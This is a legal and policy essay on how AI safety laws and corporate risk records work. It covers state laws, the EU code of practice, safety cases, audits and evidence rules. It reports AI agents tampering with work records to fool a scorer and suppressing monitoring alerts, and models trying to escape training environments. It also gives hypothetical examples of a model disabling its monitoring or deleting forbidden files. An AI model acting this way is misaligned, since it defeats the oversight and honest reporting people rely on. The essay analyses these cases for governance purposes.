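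So the state's answer was less obvious than it sounded. METR had found that the agents tampered with records of their work mostly to fool an automated scorer. A lawyer for the state could argue that the scorer was one of OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could reply that the scorer was only part of a test, and that cheating on a test does not show a greater risk of 50 deaths. OpenAI probably has the better argument about the scorer, but its argument would be weaker for the agents that it later said had suppressed monitoring alerts inside the company. Incident reports are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported those incidents.

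OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack within about two days of its monitoring alert, much sooner than SB 53 would have required. The law's weakness is that a less open company could have said nothing. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

Later that month OpenAI asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards," according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill that would slow AI development by imposing "speed limits," according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

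### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally went further than California's SB 53. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm." A court enforcing that ban would have had to decide how dangerous a model was. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. In March 2026 she signed amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York's Department of Financial Services could still write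 rules that make the duties more specific, without a new statute.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins.

An Illinois auditor will check whether the company complied with the act, not whether its models are safe, so a company that faithfully followed a reckless framework could pass. The audit should still catch a company that claims to have run a test and did not, and an outside auditor's finding would be much stronger evidence than an employee's suspicion. California also created a system for state-recognized AI auditors in September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

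| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | Company describes its use of evaluators | Same as California | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
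| Must the company justify the risk as acceptable? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### How the EU makes a company justify a risk

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control and help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. In July 2025, the EU published a Code of Practice that explains how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it obeys the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

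Under the safety chapter, a company must decide in advance how much risk it will accept. It defines measurable tiers of risk, usually based on what a model can do, and explains why a model in a given tier would be acceptable. It then tests each model against those criteria, leaving a safety margin in case the tests are wrong or safeguards fail. It may go ahead only if it concludes the risks are acceptable. Before release, it must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies this conclusion and describes the conditions that would invalidate the justification.

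Suppose a company says it will accept a model that disables its monitoring in fewer than 1% of trials, and the model does so in 8 of 1,000. The observed rate of 0.8% is below the limit, but with only 1,000 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 1.6%, so the true rate could easily be above 1%. If the company required an adequate safety margin, it would have to run more trials, improve the safeguards or hold the model back. Under SB 53, the company could just publish the 0.8%, unless its own framework required a margin.

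The EU approach puts more of the burden of proof on the company. In the benzene case, American regulators lost partly because they had expected industry to prove that a chemical was safe. European legislators have asked for something close to that, at least on paper. But the company still proposes its own limit, and the code does not specify the size of the margin. The AI Office will have to challenge weak justifications, and since the reports are mostly confidential, outsiders will have trouble judging whether it does.

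The code also treats cyberattacks as a separate kind of incident. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days, even if no one is injured. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit this description much better than California's.

OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat any developer that signed the EU code as complying with the state's own rules. The legislature did not adopt this proposal. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept equivalent federal rules in place of its own, but only for incident reports.

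### The free-speech challenge in *xAI v. Bonta*

All these American laws require companies to publish information they might prefer to keep private. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, argues that California cannot require this. In December 2025 it challenged AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train a model.

xAI's main argument is that the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. It also argues that the law is too vague, and that publishing the summaries would destroy the value of its trade secrets. Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, quotes its description of AB 2013 as "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime."

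In March 2026, a federal judge refused xAI's request for a preliminary injunction against California's AI training-transparency law. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge wrote that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it difficult to find that the company would probably win. xAI had the burden of proof, and it needed specific evidence about its own data and how disclosure would hurt it. People who want a court to stop AI development also need specific evidence.

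xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the appeal was still pending in July. The result may depend on how strictly the judges review the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which a state must have a compelling reason and choose a narrow way of pursuing it. Few laws survive that. The trial judge applied an intermediate test. California wants a lenient one, which the Supreme Court adopted in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) for factual, uncontroversial statements about a product or service.

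Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the nonprofit that later sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, joined 28 scholars and groups in filing a brief that supports California. They compare the summaries to ingredient labels. Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) adds that xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the law's supporters expect California to win, but fear that a broad ruling for xAI would also endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

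Courts could block SB 53 even if they uphold AB 2013. A list of data sources is factual, but a company's view of whether its model might kill 50 people is closer to an opinion. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children, partly because it forced them to give opinions on a controversial subject. California can answer that those reports were largely about material other people had posted, whereas SB 53 concerns the safety of a company's own product. The distinction seems sound, but no appeals court has ruled on it.

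### How a published commitment becomes evidence

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI had released such a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, apparently without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous."

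A judge deciding that dispute would need the framework, OpenAI's classification of the model and its records of the safeguards. SB 53 excuses a false statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such excuse for failing to follow the framework. No one knows how courts will read an ambiguous framework.

California had not publicly enforced SB 53 against anyone, including OpenAI, by early December. Attorney General Bonta's suit over the Hugging Face attack alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, but his announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), mentions only public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law. He could use SB 53 only for violations of policies that are part of OpenAI's published framework.

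People injured by a model may also be able to use the documents these laws require as evidence. Suppose a company's framework forbids releasing a model that disables its monitoring in 1% or more of trials. The company's model does so in 30 of 1,000 trials, or 3%, and the company releases it anyway. The model then injures someone, who sues in California. Courts there generally let a plaintiff use a defendant's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required. Breaking a rule is not automatically negligent, however, and the plaintiff would still have to prove that the company's negligence caused the injury.

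A private group might also try to base a UCL claim on a violation of SB 53. The California Supreme Court held in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) that a plaintiff can sometimes do this even when the statute violated gives private people no right to sue. Since only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, the companies would argue that the legislature meant to bar private enforcement.

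SB 53 allows a company to change its 1% limit, but the company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. If it raised the limit to 5% the day after seeing the 3% result, it could release the model before the public learned of the change. A plaintiff would then compare the date of the test with the date of the amendment. The company could reasonably defend the change if its justification described a new safeguard that made disabled monitoring less dangerous, but it would struggle to do so if only the test result had changed.

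## How to record a risk so that a board or court can use it

A plaintiff can compare the date of a test with the date of an amendment only if someone at the company wrote both down. Directors who want to show that they took a warning seriously need the same records. But employees often express concern in a form that nobody can use. Suppose an engineer at an AI company messages her manager, "This model worries me." Neither the manager nor a judge who read the message three years later could tell from it what she had seen or what she wanted the manager to do.

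### Turning a worry into a record

Suppose the model does office work on customers' computers. The engineer has noticed that when it gets stuck on a task, it sometimes deletes files the user told it to leave alone. With a few days' work, she and her colleagues could produce this record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the model gets stuck, it sometimes deletes files that the user told it to leave alone |
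| Test | 400 runs on March 3, each a different task that the model could not finish, with the tools planned for release |
| Result | Forbidden deletions in 6 runs, or 1.5% |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of about 0.7% to 3.2%, if the runs resemble real use |
| Rival explanations | A fault in the test software may have caused 2 of the 6 deletions |
| Threshold set beforehand | On February 10 the company decided to release the model only if the top of the interval was below 1% |
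| Options and costs | Release now: no cost to the company, about $6 million in damage to customers. Ask the user to approve every deletion: $1.5 million, leaving $1.2 million in damage. Retrain the model: $9 million, leaving $600,000 in damage |
| Recommendation | Add the approval step, test it with real users in 1,000 runs, and release the model if no more than 3 fail |
| Dissent | One engineer expects users to approve deletions without reading them, and wants to retrain the model |
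| Decision | The head of product accepted the recommendation on March 12 and answered the dissent in writing |
| Review | June 12, or sooner if the model gets new tools or customers report 10 such deletions |

At a rate of 1.5%, one million comparable tasks would lead to about 15,000 deletions. But 400 runs is a small sample, and the interval, which covers the true rates reasonably consistent with the result, corresponds to anywhere from about 7,000 to 32,000 deletions. A director who saw only the 1.5% would think the company knew the rate more precisely than it did.

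Even if all 400 runs had finished without a deletion, the test would still have allowed a true rate of up to about 0.75%, or 7,500 deletions in a million tasks. At that rate, the chance of seeing no deletions in 400 runs is about 5% (0.9925^400). When every run is clean, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

All these figures assume that the tests resemble real use. The model got stuck in every test, but if it gets stuck on only one in 20 customer tasks, a million of those tasks would include 50,000 comparable to the tests and lead to about 750 deletions. Tests can also make a model look too safe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use by employees of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. A model may also behave better when it recognizes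 that it is being tested. The engineer should therefore state the assumption and compare her test tasks with a sample of real ones.

Rival explanations matter less if they would not change the decision. If the test software caused two of the deletions, the rate falls to 1%, with an interval of about 0.4% to 2.5%. The model would still fail at that rate, so the company can decide before anyone finds out whether the software was at fault.

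#### Setting the threshold first

The best evidence for choosing a threshold before a test comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. In 2000, researchers began to register in advance which outcome would count. Of the trials published before then, 57% reported a benefit, compared with 8% of those published afterward. Other changes in medicine may explain part of that drop, but it is large enough to suggest that people often find a benefit when they can choose how to measure it after the test.

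OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published to comply with California and EU law, uses performance levels fixed in advance to indicate when a model may have reached a new tier of risk. The final determination also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence." Allowing for judgment is reasonable because a test can be faulty, but it also lets managers explain away an unwelcome result. Anyone who overrides a threshold should have to record the reason.

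In the invented record, the system could meet the threshold only if it deleted nothing, because a single deletion in 400 runs would put the top of the interval at about 1.4%. The company should have chosen the number of runs and the threshold together. With 1,000 runs, the system could have met the threshold with up to three failed runs.

#### Costs, dissent and the decision

The dollar figures assume one million comparable tasks in the first year and an average of $400 to restore the files each time. The team guesses that the approval step would prevent 80% of the deletions, saving customers $4.8 million at a cost of $1.5 million. Even at the low end of the interval, 7,000 deletions, it would save about $2.2 million, so a director can approve it without waiting for a better estimate. Retraining would prevent another $600,000 in damage but cost $7.5 million more.

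Companies can often state the cost of a safeguard even when they can't state its benefit. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring needs roughly 20% extra computing. A director could at least compare the cost of that computing with the cost of another two-week pause.

The dissenting engineer has a good point. The approval step would be worth its cost even if it prevented only a quarter of the deletions, but the deletion rate would still be about 1.1%, above the company's threshold. The new test therefore has to use real people, who may approve actions without reading them.

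OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September 2026, make dissent a formal step. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, they call for another employee to look for flaws in the safety argument and write a report, which the training team must answer. Any senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the training run. The evidence for assigning a critic is mixed. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), people thought of more and better solutions when someone in the group sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. A company should therefore also record objections from employees who sincerely hold them.

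*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recommends borrowing the "risk owner" from older industries, a person responsible for either accepting the remaining risk or spending more to reduce it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. Each could later claim that somebody else had decided, so the record needs the name of the person who decided and the date. Leaving out the name would seem to benefit only that person, although the case for including it is professional opinion.

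The review date matters because a sound decision can become a bad one when the model changes. OpenAI's governance framework calls for the company to document foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk "may no longer hold." In the invented record, those conditions include new tools and 10 customer complaints.

A company can fill in every field and still have poor evidence. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* proposes judging the quality of a document separately from confidence in the evidence behind it. A reader of the invented record should still ask to see the 400 transcripts.

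### Safety cases

A record about deleted files supports one claim, but a company deciding whether to train or release a model has to consider many dangers. It cannot assess the worst of them by counting failures. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a failure, and the company cannot let a catastrophe happen to measure how often it occurs. It has to use indirect evidence to argue that a catastrophe is unlikely.

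A safety case sets out that argument. The definition in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) ties it to a particular way of deploying the system, so a case for letting employees use a model does not justify selling it to the public. A much simplified safety case for a training run at OpenAI might look like this:

- **Claim:** Training this model will not harm anyone outside the company.
- **Argument:** The model cannot reach the live internet, and if it did, staff would notice and stop it before it did any damage.
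- **Evidence:** OpenAI's strongest models have tried to break out of the training environment and failed, and staff have responded quickly to test alerts.
- **Recorded doubt:** Someone may have configured a network service wrongly.

Safety engineers call a recorded doubt a "defeater" because it would defeat the argument if it proved true. This one proved true in September 2026, in the incident behind OpenAI's second pause. The second half of the argument, about stopping a problem once it was noticed, also had a weakness. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that after someone began looking into the alert, staff took another two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI has since built a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI could see what to repair because its argument had treated noticing a problem and stopping it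 as separate steps.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes how the company's reasons for thinking a model is safe change as more people use it. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not think training alone can yet prevent harm. Once employees start using the model for real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code, OpenAI can no longer contain it in the same way and relies more on the model's own behavior and on filters. After release, the company also investigates misuse. According to 日本時事新聞, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to wider use, and outsiders test the most capable models before release.

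OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls the company's safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

#### How strong the argument can be

A safety case fails if any essential step fails, so doubts accumulate quickly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small part of an argument that a model could not help with serious cyberattacks. The part had seven components, and all of them had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reader would have to be about 99.3% confident in each component, because

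0.993<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.95.

If the reader were 90% confident in each of seven components, confidence in the conclusion would be only 48%. A full safety case has many more components.

The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument has no backup. If two separate safeguards could each prevent the harm, the argument would still hold when one failed, as long as the same mistake could not defeat both. Barrett and colleagues found the probabilities very hard to estimate, but they still thought the effort improved the safety case because it showed engineers which doubts mattered most. Identifying those doubts seems a better use for the numbers than giving directors an exact level of confidence, such as 95%.

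Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers usually start safety work too late. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. Many proposed AI safety cases only test a finished model and report that it did nothing seriously harmful. Feakins and colleagues want developers to keep a hazard log, a running list of dangers and the actions taken on each, from the first design decisions until the model's retirement. The log would also be useful in court, because each entry would show what the company knew on a particular date.

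A safety case can become "paper safety," in which engineers write it to confirm what everyone already believes. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open. The people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

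Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of arguing for a conclusion. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development. The Nimrod inquiry supports Greenblatt's worry about people who start from the conclusion, but it also shows how a written safety case can help investigators afterward. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, could see from the safety case exactly which hazards nobody had dealt with.

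British nuclear regulators adopted safety cases in 1965, and several other industries followed. The argument for them rests mainly on that long professional experience. Researchers have not run controlled comparisons showing that companies with safety cases have fewer accidents than similar companies without them.

### What outside review adds

People who write a safety case want it to succeed. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six outsiders, who spent about a day a week on it for three months.

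DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and sufficiently aware of its own situation. Its tests indicated that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities. The reviewers disputed the claim that severe harm requires these abilities. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither incident involved stealth, and a model with permission to change important software might cause similar damage through one bad change.

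This objection is serious because it holds however good DeepMind's tests were. Gemini could have failed every test of stealth and still been dangerous in the wrong job. The reviewers also could not tell how much harm DeepMind counted as "severe," or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or most of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A company's own staff may overlook such gaps because they already know what they meant.

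The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and no access to its unpublished engineering records, so DeepMind may have had good answers to some of their doubts. They also praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument, without which they could not have found the problems.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors much deeper access, including to a company's staff, training records and decisions. It sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it describes as the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse when one of them stopped being true. The board would get the full report, and the public might get a summary.

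That last proposal would help directors most. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows that outsiders can find weaknesses in a company's evidence even when the public cannot see all of it. Directors who have read an unredacted outside review can also better answer the accusation that they simply believed management.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has many authors who work for organizations that evaluate AI systems or promote audits, so they have an interest in seeing audits adopted. Good independent evidence supports one of their concerns, that auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors, as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their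 readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. AI models are harder to assess than smoke, but the temptation for auditors to please the client is much the same.

### Minutes and stockholders' right to see them

The board's minutes should show when directors received a risk record, what they asked, what they decided and when they will discuss it again. Delaware judges sometimes treat missing minutes as evidence that nothing happened. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), involving the vehicle maker Kandi Technologies, the Court of Chancery inferred from gaps in the records that the audit committee had met only briefly and neglected its work. McDonald's directors escaped an oversight claim because board records showed that they had responded to warnings.

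Most corporate lawyers advise against recording every remark, because directors may speak less freely if they expect a stockholder to read their exact words. That advice is professional opinion, but a record of the four items above would follow it.

In March 2025, Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records under Section 220 of its corporation statute. A stockholder who wants to investigate possible wrongdoing must still show a credible basis for the suspicion, and must now describe the purpose and the records with "reasonable particularity." That stockholder normally gets the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials directors received "in connection with" their actions, but not employees' emails or chat messages. A judge can order the company to produce other specific records only if the stockholder shows a compelling need for them and proves by clear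 and convincing evidence that they are essential.

A stockholder could therefore probably obtain the hypothetical risk record if directors had used it to approve the release, but not if it had gone no further than the head of product. The statute is less clear about whether a stockholder could obtain the record if directors were briefed on it but took no action. This matters because stockholders who sue over ignored red flags are complaining that directors did nothing. They could still get the minutes of the briefing.

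Keeping safety warnings from the board can expose a company to a lawsuit, because stockholders can argue that it had no reporting system, as they did about Boeing. If the suit survives a motion to dismiss, they can use ordinary discovery to obtain emails and chat messages that section 220 does not reach.

### Using the record in a lawsuit

A hearsay exception lets a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it, but the company cannot rely on that exception to use the same document in its own defense. However, federal courts accept a business record as proof of its contents if someone with knowledge made it at about the time of the events, as a regular practice of the business, unless the opponent shows it is untrustworthy.

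Companies cannot count on this rule for a document written with a lawsuit in mind. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railroad offered as evidence a statement its engineer had given two days after a crossing collision. The Supreme Court refused to allow it because such statements were mainly useful "in litigating, not in railroading." An AI company that fills out the same form after every important safety test is in a much better position than one that writes a careful memo after the first complaint. California's version of the rule covers acts, conditions and events but generally not opinions, so the test result is more likely than the recommendation to be admitted as proof.

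Directors may not need the business records rule if they offer the document only to show what they knew when they voted, because they are not asking the judge to accept that its contents are true. When directors are accused of bad faith, what they knew is usually the important question.

#### What a lawyer can keep private

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts (*Upjohn Co. v. United States*, 1981). If the engineer asks the company's lawyer whether the deletions break a law, the privilege probably covers her question and the answer, but the plaintiff can still ask her under oath how many runs failed. Copying a lawyer on an ordinary engineering report does not make it privileged.

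Directors who defend themselves by saying they followed their lawyers' advice generally have to disclose that advice, even if it would otherwise be privileged. Delaware also lets stockholders see some privileged material when they show good cause. In 2014 its Supreme Court applied that exception to Walmart's internal investigation of alleged bribery in Mexico. It therefore makes sense to record the test results and the business decision in one document and the legal advice in another, so that the company can use the first document without disclosing the advice.

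#### Improvements made after an injury

Suppose the company releases the model with the approval step, a customer loses irreplaceable files, and the company then retrains the model. In a negligence suit, California's rule on later precautions would keep the customer from using the retraining to prove earlier carelessness. But the rule covers only what a company does after the injury, so the customer could still use the March record, which shows that the company considered retraining and rejected it as too expensive.

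The protection is narrower in some product cases. The California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974) that the rule does not apply to defective-product claims based on strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. Federal courts do apply their version to such claims.

#### Keeping the evidence

A company can generally delete old records under a routine policy, unless a statute requires it to keep them. Once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve whatever may be relevant. If it loses electronic evidence through carelessness, a federal judge can act to repair the harm to the other side. If it destroys the evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell jurors to assume the evidence was unfavorable to the company, or even decide the case against it.

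Google let employees' chat messages disappear after 24 hours while Epic Games was suing it over its app store. In 2023 the judge told jurors they could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google, and Google could no longer produce them to rebut that inference. The jury found for Epic on every claim, though nobody knows how much the missing messages affected the verdict.

According to 卜, OpenAI's training guidelines call for tamper-proof logs of agents' interactions during training, testing and internal use. Those logs would help engineers investigate an accident and make it much harder for anyone to argue later that a transcript was incomplete or altered.

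### Whether to write warnings down

Lawyers have good reason to worry about the invented record. It contains a prediction of about $6 million in damage to customers, a cheaper and a more expensive remedy, and a colleague's warning that the cheaper one would not work. If the company chooses the cheaper remedy and someone suffers a serious loss, the plaintiff's lawyer will show the jury that page. Meta's internal studies were damaging in much the same way.

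Cost figures may be the most dangerous part of the record. In 1981 the California Court of Appeal upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over a Pinto that caught fire after being hit from behind. The court relied partly on evidence that Ford had known of inexpensive fixes and delayed them to save money. W. Kip Viscusi (2000) described hypothetical car accidents to nearly 500 people eligible for jury service. They tended to punish a carmaker more if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. They also awarded more when the carmaker had put a higher value on each life, even though a higher value justifies more spending on safety. The participants did not deliberate as a real jury would, but the study gives some experimental support to lawyers' fear that such figures will hurt a company in court.

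Lawyers therefore commonly tell engineers to avoid speculation, discuss sensitive subjects by phone and leave conclusions about legal fault to counsel. Part of this is good advice. For an engineer who has seen six deleted files, "six forbidden deletions in 400 runs" is more accurate and easier to defend than "we are going to kill someone".

The case for saying nothing is weaker. The engineer has already sent her message, and the deletions are probably in the model's logs. Witnesses can testify about phone calls. If the company writes nothing more, the plaintiff can show that an employee was worried, but the company will have no document showing that anyone checked. Ignorance isn't a complete defense to negligence either, since a court can ask what a reasonable company would have discovered.

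A written response also helps defend against punitive damages. In California, a plaintiff usually has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that an officer, director or other senior manager acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which can include consciously disregarding people's safety. A manager who ordered a precaution, tested it and answered the dissent has good evidence against such a claim, but one who received the record and never replied is in a worse legal position than if it had not been written.

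Directors and their company can have different interests in keeping a record of the board's discussion. The record protects directors even if they chose badly, because it is evidence of good faith, but it might also help an injured customer prove that the company was careless. Without a record, directors have to rely on their memories. Tech Brew notes that the inquiry into the accusations against Sam Altman produced no written report, so OpenAI's directors would have to do this if anyone challenged their decision to keep him.

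Nobody appears to have measured whether companies that write down more warnings pay more in damages overall. Viscusi studied what people do after an accident, but a careful record may prevent some accidents. Lawyers also see many more cases in which a document hurt a client than cases in which a document led someone to fix a problem and nobody sued. Writing warnings down seems clearly worth the risk for a company that intends to act on them. A company that expects to ignore them has a legal incentive not to write them down, which is a good argument for laws like California's SB 53 that make some of the writing compulsory.
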